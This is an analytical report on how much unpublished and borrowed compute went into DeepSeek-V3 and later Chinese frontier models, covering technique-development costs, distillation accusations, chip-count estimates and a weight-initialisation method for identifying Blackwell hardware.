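In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each technique, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, including ablations. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips used, where he could find it. The table gives some of his estimates and how long each amount of compute would have taken at the speed of V3's pre-training.

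| Technique | Developer and year | FLOP | H800-hours at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | Google, 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 32 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Stanford and others, 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 500 |
| Balancing work among experts | DeepSeek, 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2,200 |
| Practice at filling gaps in text | OpenAI, 2022 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 53,000 |
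| Chinchilla scaling laws | DeepMind, 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 85,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 96,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 126,000 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 312,000 |

Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to check that the result was as good. However, they sometimes needed many chips for a short time. For example, the developers of one method of dividing a model among chips tested it on hardware with the combined peak speed of 1,536 A100s.

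Barnett then found that about half of the techniques took no more compute to develop than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half could also have been developed on eight H100s, which would cost $240,000 at the price Lambert used. He argued from these results that American export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

However, the half that fits under these limits doesn't include the techniques that DeepSeek contributed to V3. All of those took more compute than the median in the catalogue, and the GPT-2 limit would probably have ruled out every one. The result for eight H100s is weaker still, because Barnett had hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 techniques and for none of DeepSeek's. The techniques without hardware figures tend to be the ones that took more compute. He had a figure for only one of the seven that took more than 10^23 FLOP.

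New techniques have also become more expensive to develop. Among those that took a meaningful amount of compute, FLOP per technique grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The computing that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per technique roughly doubled each year. Barnett calculated that if the trend continued, the median technique in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

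### DeepSeek's own five

V3 uses 17 of the 36 techniques, and DeepSeek developed five of those 17. Three appear in the table above. The other two are DeepSeek's version of predicting an extra token and a test on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which found that training the model to fill gaps in text did no harm. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so this count may exaggerate DeepSeek's contribution.

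His estimates for the five add up to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of V3's pre-training. At V3's training speed, this would take about 440,000 H800-hours and cost less than $900,000 at $2 an hour. Judging by rated peak speeds, High-Flyer's A100 cluster could have done that much computing in 12 days at half occupancy. The experiments in DeepSeek's papers therefore don't explain why it would need 10,000 chips.

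But papers seldom include failed attempts or the rough trials researchers run before settling on a design. Barnett's totals also leave out earlier research that a technique builds on, and often the later work of checking it on bigger models. For example, they omit the paired runs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that tested V3's balancing method. Those runs used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 65 times the 2.8 × 10^21 that DeepSeek used in the paper introducing the method. Barnett also credits 8-bit training to earlier papers from other organisations, so he doesn't count DeepSeek's own 8-bit tests, which took another 2.6 × 10^23. With both sets of tests included, DeepSeek's published experiments on V3's techniques come to 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30% of the compute used to pre-train the model.

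For these reasons Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The researchers might have needed less than these figures, since a team with fewer chips might have tested the same idea on smaller models or stopped the weakest runs early. DeepSeek could have used far more than 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP to develop its five techniques, even if less than that would have been enough.

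### Techniques that pay off only at scale

Barnett counts every technique equally, whether it is a minor software improvement or the Transformer. The half of his catalogue that was cheap to develop would not help a small developer much if the valuable techniques were all in the other half, or if those techniques looked useless in small experiments.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, made a version of this argument. They measure a technique by its compute-equivalent gain:

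gain = compute needed without the technique ÷ compute needed with it

where both models must reach the same performance. A gain of 2 means that the technique halves the compute. They call a technique compute-independent if its gain is similar for small and large models, and compute-dependent if it does little or even does harm in small models but helps a lot in large ones.

From earlier papers, the team estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques had much lower gains. Rotary position embedding, which represents the order of words, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, each had a gain of 1.7. Josephson, a member of the team, put the compute-dependent share of all past gains at perhaps 99% in *How fast can algorithms advance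 capabilities?* (2025).

To test the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 in two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added techniques to a baseline model and compared how many training steps each version took to reach the same prediction error. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, a twelfth of the usual length for full-size GPT-2.

| Technique | Class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
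|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some pairs of words | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent techniques improved with size, as predicted, but neither gain reached 1, the break-even point. The experiments therefore show the techniques becoming less harmful, but they don't show the large benefits. The supposedly compute-independent gains also changed, and the combined gain fell by almost half.

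Two of the figures for the larger model also look wrong. With sparse attention or multi-query attention, the model reached a lower prediction error than the baseline in the same number of steps, so by the paper's definition both gains should be at least 1. Correcting the sparse attention figure might help the argument, because the model's error with sparse attention was clearly lower than the baseline's.

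The evidence for large gains comes entirely from other people's models, and some of it is poor. The figure of 11 for mixture of experts comes from dividing the 30.84 million H100-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by the 2.788 million H800-hours in V3's cost table. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways. Both numbers also leave out experiments, so the ratio does not compare the total compute used to develop each model.

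Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, along with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, and fitted a scaling law to each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most newer refinements gave about the same benefit at every size tested.

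Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the total gain since LSTMs was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two compute-dependent changes, the move to the Transformer and the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Extending curves from such small models to that budget is risky, and they note that the result is sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs. For mixture of experts, they took a constant twofold gain from the literature, so the two teams disagree about whether V3's central design is compute-dependent.

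Even if the best techniques yield their benefits only in large models, researchers may still discover them in small ones. The Transformer has the highest gain on Sanderson and colleagues' list, yet Google's team developed it on a single machine with eight chips, using as much compute as V3's pre-training used in about a minute. Its gain was already at least 20 at that size, so Google could see that the technique worked long before anyone knew how large the gain would become.

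In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to small models and concluded that developers should put most extra compute into model size. Later studies traced this mistake partly to the small size of those models. DeepMind used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP to correct the rule in its Chinchilla study, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gives a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at a 2023 compute budget. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would probably have kept following the wrong rule.

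Josephson discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects. Both positions imply that a developer needs a moderate number of chips for experiments but doesn't need a frontier-scale run for every idea.

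DeepSeek's own tests fit this middle view. The company compared models trained with and without predicting an extra token at two sizes. The larger pair took 78% of the compute, so DeepSeek evidently did not trust the smaller pair alone. But each larger run would have occupied the 2,048 H800s for only about 27 hours, and DeepSeek needed those chips for the final run anyway. Testing an idea on a model a third of V3's size therefore took time on the cluster but required no additional chips.

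### Experiments that others paid for

A model that was cheap to train may also depend heavily on experiments run on other companies' chips, because its developer can read about a technique that works and skip the search for it. In a hypothetical case, a leading developer tests ten ideas at $100,000 each and one succeeds. A follower that reads the resulting paper can test only that idea and save $900,000.

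Barnett estimates that the 12 published techniques in DeepSeek-V3 that came from other organisations took about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP to develop, slightly more than the five that DeepSeek developed itself. This understates how much DeepSeek benefited, because those organisations also used compute on failed attempts that they never published.

DeepSeek still used its own compute to retest some of these techniques. Meta used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP on predicting several tokens at once, and DeepSeek then used 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP on its own version. DeepSeek's tests of training models to fill gaps in text took 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP OpenAI used in the original experiments.

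Open weights, the downloadable parameters of a finished model, also let developers experiment without paying to pre-train a model themselves. DeepSeek and MiniMax both tried out reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already paid to pre-train.

Even knowing only that something is possible can help a follower. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute. Similarly, several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, including V3, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gives a speculative estimate of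 4 × 10^25 for o1.

These are good examples of quick imitation, but both comparisons cover only final training. Nobody has published how many experiments the imitators ran. Epoch AI itself doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute, partly because leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai's spending also suggests that followers still run many experiments.

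### Distillation

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers. This can replace much of the work of producing good examples and some of the trial and error of teaching a model to reason.

DeepSeek gave one measure of distillation's benefit when it trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 62.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME and 71.5% on GPQA. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9% on AIME. Epoch AI looked at several such cases and guessed that distillation could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. It also noted that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and that their developers probably still have to run large-scale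 reinforcement learning.

American companies say that Chinese developers have done this without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed all but about 3 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect answers from its models.

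The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September. MeriTalk reports that three agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies' advisory claimed that companies using this strategy had "reduced financial expenditures in training a frontier model", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

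On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity from more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. The article also reports a newer claim, from anonymous sources, that both DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It adds that no one has published server logs or training data that would confirm this.

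Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several independent researchers saw no evidence for the accusation against that model and that some credited its technical innovations.

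The accusers and the accused have commercial or political reasons for their positions. Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own logs, so their counts of exchanges deserve some weight. But the companies cannot see what a customer did with the answers or how much computing the customer saved by using them.

The case that distillation made V3 cheaper is weak. The American agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024, when DeepSeek had nearly finished the model, and DeepSeek denies deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models to V3's pre-training data. Distillation also could not explain most of the headline figure, because pre-training accounts for 96% of the $5.576 million and used 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times as many as the "billions". If DeepSeek did train V3 on another company's answers, it probably got better results from post-training and needed fewer experiments to get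 them.

### Borrowed experiments and owned chips

Reports that a model was cheap "because of hidden costs" can easily confuse the developer's own experiments with research by other companies. Meta's experiments on predicting several tokens at once helped DeepSeek, but they aren't part of DeepSeek's hidden compute, because Meta ran them. DeepSeek's hidden compute does include the tests it ran on its own version of the technique.

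In distillation, another company does the computing, but the customer normally pays for each token. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, these would cost $1 million, which would appear in MiniMax's accounts as a service fee and not in a table of GPU-hours.

The difference also affects who could repeat the achievement. A newcomer today can use the papers DeepSeek read, and DeepSeek's own, but not High-Flyer's A100s. If V3 was cheap mainly because of published research, other developers with a few thousand chips should be able to make comparable models at similar cost. If V3's low cost depended on millions of GPU-hours of private experiments, they would struggle to match it until DeepSeek published the results.

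By Barnett's estimates, DeepSeek supplied 49% of the compute used in published experiments behind V3's catalogued techniques, or 63% if its later tests of load balancing and 8-bit training are included. Unpublished work could raise or lower that share substantially, since both DeepSeek and the organisations it learned from had failures they did not report.

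## Outside evidence on which chips a developer had

DeepSeek needed chips for its unpublished experiments, so outsiders have tried to find out how many it had and which kinds. Until November 2026, they relied on analysts' estimates and officials' statements, most of which came without published evidence. That month, a researcher reported that some published models still contain numbers that depend on the type of chip that generated them.

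### SemiAnalysis's count

In the best-known estimate, published on 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China after the United States tightened its export rules. Patel and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion and that the cost of operating them was $944 million.

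Heise reported SemiAnalysis's count as 60,000 because Heise included High-Flyer's A100s. The last two columns below convert each chip type to an equivalent number of H800s, using rated peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Estimated number | Speed relative to an H800 | Equivalent in H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,200 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
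| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 |

Without the A100s, the 50,000 Hopper chips have about as much computing power as 24,500 H800s. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would have twice as much. Heise suggested that Wang had confused the H100 with the Hopper generation as a whole.

The H20s may have contributed little to V3. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had orders for many more of them, and any that arrived after December 2024 came too late for V3. H20s are also poor at training. Their fast memory makes them good at generating text, so DeepSeek more likely used them to answer users or produce training data.

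Patel and colleagues do not explain in their public text how they arrived at the count. They refer readers to the Accelerator Model, SemiAnalysis's own model of the AI chip market. They mention one piece of evidence that others could look up, DeepSeek's job advertisements, which promised unrestricted access to tens of thousands of GPUs. But a recruiter has reason to exaggerate, and the advertisements as they describe them don't settle which chips these were.

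The $1.6 billion is probably not separate evidence of the chip count, because an analyst could get it by multiplying that count by prices, in which case any error in the count would carry over to the spending. At Lambert's price of $30,000 per H100, plus Cottier and colleagues' allowance for the rest of the server, 20,000 H100s and H800s would cost just under $1 billion. The A100 cluster cost about $155 million. That leaves roughly $15,000 for each H20 with its server, which is low but not absurd. Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, a floor that is less than a third of their central figure.

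They also wrote that DeepSeek left the amount of computing out of its first paper on R1 because the number would reveal more GPUs than its public story suggested. The figure DeepSeek eventually published did not support this: 147,000 GPU-hours, with no more than 512 chips in any stage for which it gave a number. Either the guess about DeepSeek's motive was wrong or the published figure leaves out most of the work.

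### From chips held to chips used

Even a perfect count would not reveal how much computing went into V3. That depends on four quantities:

computing for V3 = chips held × hours available × occupancy × share of the time spent on V3

SemiAnalysis estimated which chips DeepSeek had, but not how much of their time went to V3. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and some of their time went to trading and serving users. The research also covered models other than V3, such as R1, whose development overlapped with V3's.

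If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s for all of 2024 and kept them busy half the time, the chips would have supplied 43.8 million GPU-hours. The table compares that supply with several amounts of work on V3.

| Work on V3 | H800-hours | Share of the supply |
|---|---|---|
| The paired tests that DeepSeek published | 0.5 million | 1% |
| The final training run | 2.8 million | 6% |
| Experiments at twice the pre-training compute | 5.3 million | 12% |
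| Experiments at four times the pre-training compute | 10.7 million | 24% |

The last two rows are the two ends of the range Lambert guessed. Everything in the table would fit on the H800s alone, so the chip count is no basis for choosing between rows. Counting the H100s and H20s too would cut each share by more than half but leave the same uncertainty.

A low count would have been more informative. If DeepSeek had owned only the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, a year at half occupancy would have supplied 9 million GPU-hours. That would not have been enough for the final run plus experiments at the top of Lambert's range, so we could have ruled out DeepSeek doing both in one year.

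Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek's chips were spread over several sites to some extent. This matters less for experiments than for the final run, because small experiments can run separately at different sites, while a large training run needs fast links between all its chips.

The $1.6 billion is even further from the cost of one model. It is 287 times DeepSeek's $5.576 million, and it covers chips that were also used to trade shares, serve users and train other models. Heise printed it under a headline about the development of V3, which it said was "probably much more expensive" than DeepSeek suggested, and called the $5.576 million a small part of the total bill. Heise was right that DeepSeek's figure leaves out research, and it never wrote that V3 cost $1.6 billion. But that was the only larger sum in the article, so a reader who wanted to know how much more V3 had cost would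 probably have settled on it.

### Officials' claims and the replies

In June 2025 American officials said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of banned H100s, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawful H800s. Both could be right if DeepSeek had H100s but trained V3 on H800s. Each side has an interest in its account, because the officials defend export controls and Nvidia wants to sell chips in China.

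The dispute over the type of chip matters less for hidden compute than for export law, because an H100 and an H800 do arithmetic at the same speed. The number of chips matters a lot, but "large volumes" could mean one thousand or twenty thousand.

The House of Representatives' select committee on China wrote in April 2025 that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips covered by American export restrictions. SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of that size less than three months earlier. The committee may have been repeating that estimate, so it would be unwise to count its figure as a second one.

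Later claims concerned Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 Blackwell chips, as Kasanmascheff notes in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Nvidia responded that it had seen nothing to substantiate the alleged smuggling but would pursue any tip. In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to NDTV Profit's *The Mystery Of 445 Rows*. In July the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, a Blackwell chip, and of using others in Thailand.

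None of this bears directly on V3, which DeepSeek finished when Blackwell chips were only beginning to reach customers. It could help explain V4, whose pre-training DeepSeek described without giving a chip count. But neither the officials nor the news outlets published technical evidence, so outsiders had to decide how much to trust them.

### How starting values can identify a chip

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The report uses only the weights, or parameters, that developers release, so others can test its evidence.

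Before training starts, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers, a step called initialisation. PyTorch, the most common software for this, uses a generator called Philox. It computes the numbers from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who uses the same seed and settings gets the same sequence.

A GPU fills the weights quickly by dividing the job among many parallel workers called threads. Its threads belong to processing units called streaming multiprocessors, and Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the number of threads per unit as 2,048 for a large initialisation. The total therefore depends on the chip:

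| Chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (the SXM version), H200 and H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Each thread has its own sequence of numbers and places them at regular intervals. If there are n threads, and one counts both threads and positions from zero, then in simplified form

position p holds number ⌊p ÷ n⌋ + 1 from thread (p mod n)

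where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "p mod n" is the remainder when p is divided by n. On an H100, position 300,000 holds the second number from thread 29,664. On a B300 the same position holds the first number from thread 300,000. With the same seed, the two chips put many of the same numbers in different places, and the arrangement shows how many threads did the work.

Training then overwrites most of the starting values, but not all. A language model has a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Some tokens never appear in the training text, so training can leave their rows exactly as the software first filled them. Other weights change but keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

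DePue does not know the seed or the number of threads, so he tries combinations of the two and keeps the one that best reproduces the surviving pattern. He then checks that combination, without further adjustment, against weights he had kept out of the search.

### Could the matches be luck?

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, and among that many, some will match fairly well by accident. He measures each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds ordinary random variation. If N unrelated combinations produce scores that follow a normal distribution, the best of them should reach roughly

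√(2 × ln N) = √(2 × ln(6 × 10^12)) ≈ 7.7 sigma

which agrees with the report's figure of about 8. The strongest match for each of the six models that he links to Blackwell is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test that he reports reaches 20. That rules out luck. It does not rule out a different machine that happens to arrange numbers in the same way.

He also tested real chips. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3 and in V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, which made them convenient to compare. A Russian news report, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), gives the results. For V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and a B300 could not. For V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit, while the H100 reproduced none. Another 16 rows matched closely on the B300,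 and training had partly changed the remaining 8. Changing the seed by one also eliminated the matches. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested.

Another check used 24 models whose developers had publicly stated which chips they used, and the method agreed every time. If those models are typical, the true error rate could still be up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. DePue also examined Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of the model's training, and the method finds the GB200's 152 processing units.

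Independent checking is still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue said unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the result. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, so anonymous endorsements from their staff add little. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code covered five sets of weights, but not V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. NDTV Profit wrote that DePue had not yet released his code and logs, while Kasanmascheff wrote that he offered scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request. These accounts may differ because they describe different days. Since the weights are public and anyone can rent a B300, a false claim about V4-Flash would be fairly easy to expose.

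### Six models matched to Blackwell

DePue matched six models from four Chinese companies to Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper.

| Company | Last listed model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Processing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
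| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six models amount to five independent cases. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and may simply be K3 with more post-training.

The Hopper result for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, but cannot confirm it. The H800, the H200 and the SXM version of the H100 all have 132 processing units and leave the same pattern, so the method can't settle the dispute between Nvidia and the American officials over H100s.

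DeepSeek's two V4 models match different layouts, so if both matches are right, the company had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. That makes the earlier claims that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips more believable, but it doesn't support the details about smuggling or Inner Mongolia.

Other developers had not made the same change. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match the pattern of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it.

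DePue found one other chip that could have produced the Blackwell patterns, AMD's MI300X. It has 304 processing units, and when he set a real one to use only 148 or 152 of them, it reproduced the same layouts. The United States also restricts exports of this chip to China. To tell the two manufacturers' chips apart, he used a calculation for which they give slightly different results. V4-Flash had 377 surviving values for which the Nvidia and AMD results differed. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's and none matched AMD's.

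The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a company would have had to configure the whole cluster that created the weights in the same unusual way. That argument seems stronger for MiniMax-M3 than for the four models with 152 units. Since 152 is half of 304, an engineer might have had an ordinary reason to split each chip in two, but MiniMax-M3's 148 would be an odd number to choose.

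### From starting weights to training

The pattern identifies the chip that filled in the starting values, a step that takes very little time compared with training. A company could initialise a model on one machine and train it on another. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that the pattern "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwell chips also did the training.

The conclusion is still reasonable. Engineers normally have no reason to create the starting values on separate hardware, so the simplest explanation for a Blackwell pattern is that the training run started on Blackwell chips. The 24 checks support this, because they compare the pattern with the hardware developers said they had used. If developers often initialised models on one generation of chips and trained them on another, some of the checks would probably have shown a mismatch. But a run can move to another cluster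 after it starts, and a company short of Blackwell chips has more reason to mix generations than one that can buy as many as it likes.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, builds on weights that match Hopper, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later, on a newer machine.

Much of the press coverage did not distinguish initialisation from training. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* mentions only training. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026) went further, reporting that most of the models had been trained on a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell chips, although its only example was Kimi K2.7-Code. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, opened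 with the same claim about training but later added that the findings did not show training entirely on Nvidia chips. DePue's own report adds to the confusion, because its list of findings says the six models read as "Blackwell-trained".

The weights also don't show where a chip was or who owned it. Chinese companies can use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwell chips, and Tom's Hardware concluded that renting the chips abroad does not seem to be illegal. Buying them can be illegal, because American licensing rules also cover some exports to other countries when the buyer's parent company is Chinese. DePue does not claim to have shown that any company broke the law. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from the companies he names.

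Experiments leave this kind of trace only if their weights end up in a released model. V3's weights match Hopper chips, and they would do so however many small experiments DeepSeek had run on High-Flyer's A100s. Data generation also leaves no such trace, because nothing in a model shows which chips generated its training examples.

A missing pattern also proves little. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer can generate a model's starting values on an ordinary processor, which leaves no GPU pattern, or on an old chip before moving the model to a new one. Now that the method is public, companies that want to hide their hardware have a reason to use these workarounds. A Blackwell pattern is therefore good evidence that a developer had access to Blackwell chips, but finding a Hopper pattern instead is only weak evidence that it didn't.

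### How large were the clusters?

DePue also estimated how many chips each training run needed, on the assumption that the chips that initialised a model also trained it. His calculation is

chips = 6 × active parameters × tokens ÷ (peak speed × 0.35 × length of the run)

where 0.35 is the assumed utilisation. He assumed that most of the runs lasted two to three months, and V4-Flash's six to eight weeks.

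| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The highest figure in each row is at least eight times the lowest, and according to The Vanguard, DePue has little confidence in these numbers. Some press accounts give higher figures, though these are still within his ranges. The Russian report gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs, whereas the best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. The higher figures may come from another version of DePue's report, which The Vanguard says he revised on the day it came out.

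DePue tested the calculation on V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. This match is weaker support than it looks, because V3's pre-training averaged about 34% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, almost exactly the 35% that he assumes. With that assumption, any similar length of run would have given a close answer. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the utilisation for V4.

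The Information's report of about 2,000 Blackwell chips fits the V4 estimates reasonably well. That many chips could have trained V4-Pro in roughly three months and V4-Flash before or after it. But the estimates' ranges are so wide that a report of 1,000 or 5,000 chips would have fitted too.

DePue priced the clusters at about $70,000 per chip, based on a Wall Street Journal article that said 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, would cost more than $2.5 billion to install in Malaysia. At that price, the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together would cost more than half a billion dollars. The report describes these sums as covering "only the final training runs", but they are the purchase price of machines that would keep working for years.

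Cottier and colleagues' amortisation formula gives a very different cost for the run itself. If V4-Pro took 2,250 chips for two and a half months, the cluster would cost about $158 million to buy. The run would take 469 chip-years, and with the chips losing value at the formula's yearly rate of 0.32, it would use up

469 × $70,000 × 0.32 ≈ $10.5 million

or one fifteenth of the purchase price. V4-Pro's arithmetic, priced as H800 time at V3's speed and $2 an hour, comes to about $16 million, so the two methods roughly agree on the size of the bill for a final run. In the remaining nine and a half months of the year, the same cluster could do almost four times as much computing as the run had taken, and a V3-style cost table for V4-Pro would include none of it.

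## Correcting a headline figure in comparisons, forecasts and legal thresholds

Nobody outside DeepSeek can fill in the work that V3's cost table leaves out, but other developers' budgets suggest how large it might be. If final runs take up a share s of a developer's spending on R&D compute, a simple correction is

development cost ≈ headline figure ÷ s

Dividing DeepSeek's $5.576 million by Denain and Wu's central estimates of that share gives about $25 million using MiniMax's 22.6%, $45 million using Z.ai's 12.3% and $58 million using OpenAI's 9.6%.

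### A range for DeepSeek-V3

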